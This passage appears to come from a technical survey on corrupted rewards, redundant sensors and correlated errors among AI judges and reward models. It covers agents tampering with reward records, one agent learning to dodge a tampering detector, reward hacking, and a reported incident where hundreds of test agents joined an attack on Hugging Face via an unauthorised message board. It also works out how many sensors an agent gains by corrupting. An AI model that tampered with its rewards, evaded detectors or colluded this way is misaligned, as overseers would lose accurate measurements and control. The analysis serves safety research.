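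Limiting the number of corrupt states to f doesn't help by itself, even in an easy world where the agent can reach any state, stay there, and find many states with high rewards. Suppose ten states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. An agent that maximises observed reward settles in the state with an observed reward of 1. But the observed rewards would be the same in a world where that state's true reward is 0.1 and the state with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Only two states are corrupt in that world, yet the agent loses 0.9 per step. With N such states, the loss is 1 − 1/N per step.

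Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can lose just as much if it seeks the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence. After exploring, the agent favours some state, but that state could have the lowest true reward in another world that produces the same observations. The agent does as well as possible on average over the worlds it considers likely, which guarantees nothing about the worst one. Each state's reward is observed only from that state, which amounts to having a single sensor, and a single sensor tolerates no corruption.

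### Learning about one state from another

Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive a report on the reward of another state. For example, a software agent might receive a score for one task while working on another. If a state is corrupt, any report the agent receives there may be false, whichever state it describes.

Their example has two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one of the states is corrupt. The last row of this table adds a case in which the reports conflict:

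| Feedback | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | True rewards that fit (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled, reports agree | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Decoupled, reports conflict | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |

With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both states to be corrupt. With decoupled feedback, if both states report (0, 1), any other answer would require both to be corrupt, so the agent knows both rewards. If the reports conflict, the agent knows that one state is corrupt but not which. Like two thermometers, two observers can therefore detect one corruption but can't always correct it.

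Under the general theorem, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from more than 2f states, the familiar count, or from at least one state known to be uncorrupted, which acts as a trusted sensor.

This condition separates several ways of teaching an agent what people want:

- **Ordinary reinforcement learning** gives each state one observer, itself, so the condition fails if even one state may be corrupt.
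- **Watching a person act** reveals which nearby states the person prefers, and this may leave too few observers for each state.
- **Stories** about good and bad conduct can describe any state and can reach the agent almost anywhere.
- **Occasional careful evaluation** by a person can take place in a laboratory that the designers have secured, which serves as the trusted state.

Everitt and colleagues consider the last two workable under reasonably realistic assumptions, and expect a combination of sources to be safest.

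### What the theorem assumes

The number f is fixed in advance, and the agent's actions can't change which states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent's actions can change this. Suppose a world has ten states, and in one of them the agent can permanently alter the program that records rewards. To keep the corruption function fixed, the model needs two copies of every state, one with the program intact and one with it altered. Ten of the 20 states are corrupt, so a majority vote would need more than 20 observers for each state, but there are only 20 states. The alteration also breaks the assumption that the agent can always get back to any state.

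Whether a report is corrupt also depends only on the agent's state when it receives the report, not on the state the report describes. This assumption suits a faulty sensor, but if a supervisor wrongly believes that the shower is a good place for the robot, the robot will receive the same false report wherever it is, and every state where it receives that report counts as corrupt. Everitt and colleagues suggest that such misjudgements need different assumptions. They also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, although recovering a system's state can itself require many honest sensors.

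Finally, the agent in the proof wanders at random until it has received every available report. This takes at most 4D·a^(2D)·N³ steps on average, for N states, a actions, and a distance of at most D steps between any two states. For an open five-by-five grid with five actions, D is 8 and the limit is about 76 quadrillion steps. Better exploration would be far quicker, and the formula is there only to prove that the time is finite. The more serious problem is that exploring freely is safe only if no action does lasting harm.

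### Seeking the true reward or maximising the observed one

An agent with enough information to learn the true reward may still not pursue it. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions, an agent that maximises its expected true reward has an average regret per step that falls to zero over time. Their proof compares this agent with a policy that first learns all the true rewards and then acts on them, whose average regret also falls to zero. The agent chooses the best policy by its own beliefs, so on average over those beliefs it does at least as well as any other policy it could have chosen.

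Ordinary training selects behaviour by the observed reward instead. Suppose a training program records the median score of five judges, and every honest judge gives an attempt the 6 it deserves. If the agent makes two judges report 10, the median stays at 6, but if it makes three do so, the median rises to 10.

An agent trained on the median score gains four points by corrupting a third judge. An agent that seeks the true reward has no reason to do this, because a false score doesn't improve the attempt and destroys evidence the agent needs. The bound guarantees a correct reward while at most two judges are corrupted, but the agent trained on the median only starts to benefit when it corrupts a third. The theorem assumes that at most f judges are corrupted, so it does nothing to keep an agent from corrupting more.

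An agent that seeks the true reward can still end up maximizing the observed one. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, consider a chess-playing agent that doesn't know what its designers want and infers it from the rewards it receives. If it takes each reward at face value, it concludes that any position that comes with a reward of 1 is good. Its estimate of how good the outcome is then always equals the observed reward, so it gains as much from altering its reward sensor as an agent that cares only about the reward. The agent that seeks the true reward in the 2017 paper avoids this problem because its beliefs allow for corruption.

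Everitt and Hutter's solution is to let the agent take an action only if two predictions match. One is what its reward sensor will show, and the other is what reward the resulting position deserves according to the agent's present beliefs about what its designers want. Suppose the agent considers a position equally likely to be a win or a loss. Altering the sensor would make a reward of 1 certain, but under the agent's beliefs that reward has a probability of one half, so the rule forbids the alteration. Everitt and Hutter prove that, among the permitted actions, the agent's choice depends only on the positions it expects and its present beliefs about what its designers want.

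The proof covers a single action and assumes an agent that makes both kinds of prediction in a form that can be checked. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to give an agent two sets of beliefs that reliably agree when there has been no tampering. Training a neural network on a reward doesn't by itself produce such an agent.

### Choosing at random among good options

When decoupled feedback isn't available, Everitt and colleagues turn to quantilisation, which they take from Taylor (2016). A quantilising agent picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is probably safe even though no single apple is known to be good.

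Suppose there are 1,000 states and at most one is corrupt. The best threshold is then 0.968. Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common, in the sense that at most a share δ of the states have a reward below δ, for any δ. About 32 states or more therefore pass the threshold. The chance of picking the corrupt one is at most about 1 in 32, so the agent can expect a true reward of at least 0.94 per step. In general, with f corrupt states out of N, its average regret per step is at most

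1 − (1 − √(f/N))².

| Share of states that are corrupt | Largest average regret per step |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.75 |

Under the majority bound, protection is complete up to a limit and absent beyond it. Here, protection is never complete and weakens quickly well before half of the states are corrupt.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four good tiles had a true reward of 0.9. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and earned an average true reward of 0.03 or less. With a threshold of 0.2, the quantilising agent earned 0.38 with one good tile, 0.59 with two and 0.74 with four. Choosing at random among the tiles with high observed rewards would give similar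 averages of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72. Results varied widely between runs because each depended on which tile the agent happened to pick.

The agent has to choose among sources of reward rather than ways of reaching them. If one of ten actions leads to a good state and the other nine lead to the same corrupt state, an agent that picks an action at random ends up in the corrupt state nine times out of ten, while one that picks a state at random ends up there half the time. Everitt and colleagues define a version of this method for worlds where an agent can't stay in one place, but say that it takes too much data and computation to be practical.

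Whether quantilisation would protect against a trained agent depends on how rare tampering is among the options that score well. Everitt and colleagues speculate that it may be rare, because overriding a sensor could take a long and deliberate sequence of actions. They also note that circling in the boat race scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent that accepted the lower score would have many winning routes to choose from. Software tests are a less favourable case, because an agent with write access to a test suite may have far more ways to fake a pass than to repair the bug.

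### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupling to the training procedure itself. At each step, the agent picks two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to score the other. The score takes the action's long-term consequences into account, and the training procedure adjusts the policy using only that score.

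Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor scores at 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to whatever score the system records at that step. Ordinary training records 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it reinforces pressing. With decoupled approval, an agent that presses half the time adds 10 to half of the scores, whichever action it asked about. Questions about working then score 6 on average and questions about pressing score 5, so training favours working by the correct margin of 1.

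Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training update is the same as it would be without corruption, provided that tampering adds the same amount to every score, regardless of which action is being scored. This guarantee holds for any number of corrupt states, but only for this form of corruption, whereas in the rest of the theory a corrupted sensor can show any value.

Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandising if it raises only its own score, and such actions violate the assumption. If pressing the button adds 10 only to scores for pressing, and the agent presses half the time, then pressing scores 5 on average when the agent asks about it, while working scores 1. If the agent presses less than 10% of the time, working still scores higher. They suggest, without proving it, that the protection may hold if such actions are rare enough.

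Their experiments used a simulated avatar that collected apples in a 3D environment. The system recorded each score as the distance between two blocks, which the avatar could push or throw. The table gives their results for one task, where an episode counts as tampering if the recorded score was ever wrong by more than 10:

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
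|---|---|---|
| From rewards it couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |
| From rewards it could alter | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| From approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| From decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The 6% in the first row is presumably accidental, since that agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. The last two rows use policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly. With Q-learning, the rate fell from 26% to 12%. The detector had worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it, but an agent trained against the penalty learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

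The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards. The experiments therefore tested whether an agent would tamper with the record of accurate scores, but not whether it could mislead the network that produced them. They used only two runs of each method.

### Results since 2025

Recent theoretical work is mostly about how much error remains when an opponent corrupts a known share of the training data. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, study an agent that tries each action in each state many times. Each time, with a fixed probability below one half, an opponent chooses the reward the agent observes. Their method stores all the rewards for each state and action, discards the extreme ones and averages the rest. It also rejects averages outside a plausible range.

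*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) studies human preference data like the data Christiano and colleagues collected, except that people compare two answers from a language model. The opponent can inspect the whole data set and change up to a given share of the labels, again below one half.

| Result | Share the opponent may corrupt | Error that remains with unlimited data |
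|---|---|---|
| Maity and Mitra, honest rewards vary | Below one half | In proportion to the square root of the share |
| Maity and Mitra, honest rewards are exact | Below one half | None |
| Zhou and colleagues, general case | Below one half | In proportion to the square root of the share |
| Zhou and colleagues, data that covers every kind of difference between answers | Below one half | In proportion to the share |

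Maity and Mitra compare two worlds that look the same to the learner to prove that no method can avoid the error in the first row. Suppose a state shows a reward of 100 on 1% of visits and 0 on the rest. Those rewards may be real, in which case the state is worth 1 per visit on average, or an opponent may have inserted the 100s, in which case it is worth nothing. Their lower bound on the error also grows with the weight that the agent gives to the future. If a reward one step later counts for 99% as much as one now, the bound is 100 times as high as for an agent that considers only the present step. When honest rewards are exact, the median of the rewards for each action recovers the true value, as it does with thermometers.

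A method that tolerates a corrupted share below one half can still learn the wrong preferences. If 60 of 100 honest people prefer answer A and 40 prefer B, an opponent can reverse the majority by changing 11 labels from A to B. Zhou and colleagues' guarantee also weakens quickly as the limit on the size of the reward function rises. It multiplies the corrupted share by about 5 when the limit is 1 and by about 150 when the limit is 5. Their proofs assume that rewards are a linear function of known features of the answers.

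*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites differing results on how much preference data an attacker must change to mislead training. Nika and colleagues proved in 2025 that it may take a large number of added comparisons, while a 2026 paper describes attacks that flip only a small, carefully chosen subset of the existing labels.

Other recent papers extend the theory to further settings:

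- *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers environments that change in response to the agent's policy. It uses a median to filter out corrupted values, which works while they make up less than half, and its main analysis assumes that the record of states and actions is honest.
- *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) covers several agents that learn from preference data of which an opponent has corrupted a fixed share.
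- *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) covers an agent that collects comparisons as it learns and tries to do well in its worst outcomes. Its guarantee depends on the total amount of corruption, and its method gives less weight to comparisons about which it is more uncertain.

The shares in the table don't cover the kind of corruption that Everitt and colleagues started from. Every reward the robot observes in the shower is false, so the corrupted share for that state is 100%, however rarely the robot goes there. Maity and Mitra exclude this case because their opponent's chance of corrupting a reward doesn't depend on the state or the action.

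The learner also cannot influence the corrupted share in either paper. Maity and Mitra treat it as a fixed probability, and Zhou and colleagues' data set is complete before training starts. An agent that trains on its own attempts can raise the share by tampering more often. One model in the Countdown experiment ended up tampering in more than half of its attempts, which is more than either result allows.

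## Whether redundant sensors and judges fail independently

The bounds hold whether sensors fail separately or because of a single event, as long as no more than f fail. The usual reason for assuming this limit is that several failures at once are unlikely. That reasoning depends on the failures being independent, meaning that one sensor's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

### What a common cause costs

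Suppose that each of seven sensors gives a false reading 5% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only when at least four are false at once, which happens about 0.02% of the time. But sensors can also fail together from a common cause, a single event or weakness that affects several supposedly separate components. If a fault in a shared power supply falsifies all seven readings 1% of the time, the majority is wrong at least that often.

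| Sensors | Majority false, independent failures only | Majority false, common cause added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 1.02% |
| 15 | 0.00002% | 1.00% |

With seven sensors, the shared power supply makes a false majority about 50 times as frequent, and increasing the number of sensors to 15 then helps almost not at all. Yet the supply causes only about one in six of each sensor's failures, so an engineer who tested the sensors one at a time could easily overlook it. Moving four of the seven sensors to a separate, reliable supply would reduce the frequency of false majorities to about 0.2%, a far greater improvement than adding eight sensors.

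An agent that can edit a log shared by all seven sensors can corrupt them together, however rarely they break down by themselves.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software doesn't wear out, so when redundant programs fail together, the cause is usually a design mistake. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter accepts the output that most versions give. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991) explains that the idea comes from hardware, where physical wear produces independent failures and redundancy works well. Redundancy doesn't automatically work as well for software.

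Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether programs written separately from one specification fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

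Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults the researchers examined first all occurred at both universities. The researchers suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same error.

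Their published counts also show that a single program failed on about 702 inputs per million. In an average group of three, two or more programs failed together on about 37 per million, so majority voting would have made failure about 19 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about one input per million, and voting would have made failure several hundred times rarer.

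Knight and Leveson warn that they studied only one application, that the programs had at most 1,004 lines, and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. They conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some of its proponents disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A formal model by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggests that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce shared failures.

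Engineers have used diverse programs mostly to detect errors. On the Airbus A310, two different programs on different microprocessors control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs stay too far apart. The pilots can then land by a backup procedure. This detects any mistake that only one program makes, but it misses a mistake that both programs share, because their outputs still agree.

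It is hard to establish by testing how much diversity helps. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failure at the reliability that life-critical systems need. A joint failure that happens once in a billion hours, for example, would take about 114,000 years of testing to observe. The same difficulty applies to Castro and Liskov's advice to run different software on each replica. Different software makes it less likely that one bug corrupts more than f replicas, but nobody can calculate the new probability from the number of versions.

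The cost of writing several versions used to limit such experiments. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have resumed them now that language models write programs cheaply. But if one model writes all the versions, any mistake it tends to make can appear in each of them.

### Language models that share mistakes

Different language models also make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models' answers to another 14,042. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often they chose the same answer.

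| Question set | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| 349 models, up to ten options per question | 42% | 13% |
| 71 models, four options per question | 60% | 33% |

Matching errors are the harmful ones for a vote, as in the four-thermometer example.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. Pairs of more accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where known, architecture. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them. Judges from different companies may therefore be less varied than their names suggest.

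When one model judges whether another's answer is right, it marks as correct any mistake it would make itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, and did so most for models from its own company or family.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a different measure of similarity, which compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would. It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Nine judges marked the free-text answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers, and every judge gave higher marks to models similar to itself. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, and the link remained after the researchers adjusted for the answering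 models' accuracy. In one example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, but did not establish why. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

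### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Statisticians convert a panel with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent judges. If the errors of every two of n judges have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that the judges always err together, the average of their verdicts varies as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. However large n becomes, this number never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.4, no panel is worth more than 2.5 independent judges.

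*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether nine models from seven families make independent errors as judges. The judges labeled 1,000 sentence pairs by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For each pair, the label that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Nine judges with the same accuracy and independent errors would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

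A majority vote among nine judges tolerates four wrong ones, but here at least five were wrong on 28% of the pairs. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the 100 people often disagreed too. But Kohli found that people's disagreement about each pair explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their error rates with a standard statistical method, recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

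More recent models are more accurate and share more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to choose the better of two answers and compared several panels on the same 400 examples:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
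| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Those six and the five small models, one prompt each | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The first panel's figure counts ties as wrong. At a correlation of 0.56, two judges who are each wrong 8% of the time are both wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent, so when one errs, the other usually does too. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as those from the same company.

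Adding the small models to the six large ones doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to, because small and large models tend to fail on different examples. The three-judge panel was still more accurate, so Hossain and colleagues warn that this number doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. On 300 safety examples, where the large models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% accuracy against 68.0% for the three-judge panel.

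Voting can also lose a correct answer that some judges have. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. As when half or more of the sensors are corrupted, the truth was nearly always among the candidates, but counting votes couldn't reliably identify it. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring which errors the judges share on a small set of examples with trusted labels, which serve as a trusted sensor.

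No agent was trying to exploit these judges, yet on a sizeable share of questions more of them erred than a majority vote can tolerate. An agent trained on a panel's verdicts could learn to produce answers that its judges get wrong together, without altering any of the judges.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often train a language model on scores from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer. If training optimizes that score hard enough, it keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether using several reward models could prevent this.

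A large reward model stood in for human judgment, and five much smaller reward models were trained on its preferences. In some tests, a quarter of the preference labels were deliberately reversed. The five models had the same data and settings and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. The experiment compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises disagreement.

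Suppose an answer deserves a 6, and the penalised mean subtracts half the variance. If four models give the answer 6 and one gives it 11, the mean is 7, the lowest score is 6 and the penalised mean is 5. If all five give it 11, all three methods return 11. Taking the lowest score is like requiring all the thermometers to agree. It stops a false high score unless every model gives one, but it undervalues a good answer that a single model dislikes.

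In one test, the system generated up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Taking the lowest of the reward models' scores or their penalised mean prevented overoptimization, but taking the plain mean didn't when some labels were wrong. Overoptimization was harder to prevent when training the language model itself. The lowest score and the penalised mean both reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

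In *Helping or Herding?*, later in 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion. Ensembles did better when their members had differed since the earliest stage of training than when they differed only in the final stage. But some reward hacking still occurred with both kinds of ensemble, because all the members made similar errors.

Later work reduced the compute that ensembles need without making them more diverse. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three separate reward models with one network that has three output layers, and got similar results. Because the three outputs share nearly all of the network, this suggests that such ensembles help by smoothing out small random differences. That smoothing doesn't protect against a mistake that comes from the common training data.

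### Agreement protocols run by language models

The 3f + 1 bound assumes that the honest computers carry out their protocol exactly. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether language models can fill that role. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50. In every round it saw the others' proposals, made its own and voted on whether to stop. The agents succeeded if, within 50 rounds, they all settled on a number that one of them had started with.

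Groups of agents succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs when none of the agents were corrupted. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Groups of four did better than groups of 16. Mentioning in the instructions that corrupted agents might be present lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding one to four corrupted agents to eight honest ones lowered the success rate further. Most failed runs never finished, and agreement on a wrong value was rare.

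An ordinary program could solve the version without corrupted agents in one exchange, for example by having everyone adopt the lowest number proposed, so the difficulty came from the agents. An agent that can't follow a protocol reliably counts toward f even if it isn't malicious. Both models were small and from one family, Qwen3, so more capable models may do much better. The corrupted agents also had to send everyone the same message, which makes the problem easier.

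Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, use the models to judge answers while ordinary code handles the filtering. An earlier method had relied on how confident each agent claimed to be, which a corrupted agent can simply overstate. In theirs, each agent takes these steps in every round:

1. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores every answer it receives for correctness.
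3. It discards up to f of the lowest-scoring answers, provided that they score below its own.
4. It revises its answer in the light of the rest.

One experiment used seven agents, four running a strong model, two running a weak one, and one corrupted. It set f, the number of faulty agents allowed for, to 3, so the weak agents counted as faults too. When every agent could communicate with every other, the strong agents' accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 81% to 78%. Under the earlier method, it fell from 81% to 50% on mathematics problems and from 85% to 17% on common-sense questions.

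The protocol kept the strong agents close to their starting accuracy but didn't improve it. Lee and colleagues prove that an agent rates every answer it keeps at least as high as some reliable agent's answer. If its ratings are wrong in the same way as its neighbours' answers, the filter keeps the error. They don't consider tasks without a checkable answer, for which the guarantee is less informative.

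*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) separates the agents that write answers from those that score them. It combines the scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores, which tolerates corruption of fewer than half of them. The method assumes that both groups have an honest majority and that honest agents don't produce unusually bad answers. In the paper's tests, corrupted scorers always gave full marks to corrupted answers and zero to honest ones. The method would fail even without corruption if the scorers all preferred the same bad answer.

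### A safety design based on 3f+1

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose building AI systems from 3f + 1 separate modules that vote on every important decision. They recognise that identical copies could all fail in the same way, and recommend modules with different designs, training data, hardware and suppliers. They also want each module isolated so that it can influence the others only through its vote.

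One paper gets its diversity from N-version programming and from training the same kind of network with different data or starting values. It says diversity ensures other modules are "less likely to suffer the exact same flaw". This is true of Knight and Leveson's programs, but it isn't enough to choose f, the number of faults to tolerate. Four modules tolerate one fault, so a mistake that two modules share exceeds the limit. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in a random seed, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models.

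One of their examples is a self-driving car with five modules. Four classify an object on the road as a harmless plastic bag, the fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. That is right if the fifth module is faulty. But if the other four share a weakness, such as failing to recognise people in unusual positions, the vote overrules the only module that recognised the person. The car could avoid this by braking whenever any module detects a person, just as Marzullo's relief valve opens when any possible pressure is too high, but it would then make some unnecessary stops.

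Some designs need fewer than 3f + 1 modules to tolerate f faulty ones, since 2f + 1 are enough when one trusted voter collects all the outputs. Neither number helps if the modules' errors aren't independent.

### Seven hundred of twelve hundred agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the following month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. That is more corrupted members than a group of 1,200 can tolerate with either a protocol that uses unsigned messages, where the limit is 399, or a majority vote counted by a trusted reader, where it is 599.

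However, the incident doesn't show that 700 of the agents would have lied as judges, because joining an attack is different from giving a false report. The agents also weren't voters in a protocol. Nobody had asked them to report on anything together, nobody was combining their answers, and nobody had chosen a number of faulty agents, f, to tolerate.

The agents may plausibly have influenced one another, since they exchanged messages on a board that nobody had authorised. But 1,200 independent agents, each with a 58% chance of joining, would give about the same count, so one incident can't show which explanation is right.

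The number does count against choosing f on the assumption that misbehaving agents will always be a small minority. Under either explanation, whatever led one agent to take part was present for hundreds of others. Anyone planning to have many agents check one another would need evidence of how those agents behave under the conditions they will work in, including whether they can communicate, before assuming that fewer than a third or a half will fail together.

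## What training does to the number of corrupted measurements

The theorems take the number of corrupted measurements, f, as given. When an agent trains on the readings, f instead depends on how much reward each corruption adds and what the agent gives up to make it.

### An illustration with five sensors

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Five sensors check whether an agent has done a task. The agent hasn't, so every honest sensor reads 0. The agent can make any sensor read 1 at a cost of 0.15, and the full reward is 1. The cost stands for anything that lowers the agent's average reward, such as time it could have used otherwise or attempts that fail. The table shows the reward minus the cost under three aggregators:

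| Sensors corrupted | Mean | Majority | All must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the mean, each corruption adds 0.2 to the reward and carries a penalty of 0.15, so the agent gains 0.05 from corrupting a sensor even if it corrupts no others. Under a majority rule, the agent loses by corrupting one or two sensors, but corrupting three gives it the largest gain in the table. The agent gains most by corrupting one more sensor than the rule tolerates, as was also true for the five judges whose median set the reward. If all five sensors must agree, the agent has to corrupt all five and gains only 0.25.

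Each corrupted sensor subtracts 0.15 from the agent's return. If seven sensors must all agree, faking a success subtracts 1.05, which is more than the reward of 1. If only a majority of the seven must agree, the agent can corrupt four, lose 0.60 and still gain 0.40. A majority rule needs 13 sensors to require seven corruptions, if the designer wants an odd number to avoid ties. In general, the agent loses by corrupting sensors when the number of matching readings the rule requires, times the amount each corruption subtracts, exceeds the reward.

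With seven sensors, the agent also no longer gains by corrupting sensors under the mean, because each corruption adds only 0.143 to the reward, less than its cost. But if one of the seven has a corruption cost of only 0.12, the agent gains by corrupting that sensor alone. If all seven had to agree, faking the result would still have a total cost of 1.02.

The agent can also earn the reward by doing the task. If the penalty for the work is 0.4, the agent nets 0.6, slightly more than the 0.55 it would net by corrupting three of five sensors under a majority rule. If the penalty is 0.5, corruption yields more. Sensors that are good enough for an easy task may therefore not be good enough for a hard one.

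Training also reinforces only what the agent tries. Suppose that at first the agent accidentally corrupts each of the five sensors in 1% of attempts, independently. Under the mean, about one attempt in 20 earns reward from corruption. Under a majority rule, about one in 100,000 does, and if all five must agree, one in ten billion. This rarity protects against an agent that learns by trial and error, but an agent that plans can work out which sensors it needs to corrupt. An agent can also learn from examples, as some of the models in the Countdown experiment did.

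### One weakness that reaches every sensor

Suppose that all the sensors write their readings to one file, and that editing the file lowers the agent's reward by 0.30 however many readings it changes. The agent's net gain is 0.70 under any of the three aggregators, whether there are five sensors, 13 or a thousand. One edit takes the number of corrupted sensors from zero to all of them, so adding sensors doesn't reduce the gain.

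Spreading the sensors over several machines helps only to the extent that the machines don't share weaknesses. If 13 sensors run on three machines in groups of five, four and four, any two machines together have a majority of the sensors. If corrupting each machine takes 0.30 from the agent's reward of 1, corrupting two takes 0.60 and leaves 0.40. Corrupting seven sensors separately would take 1.05, which is more than the whole reward.

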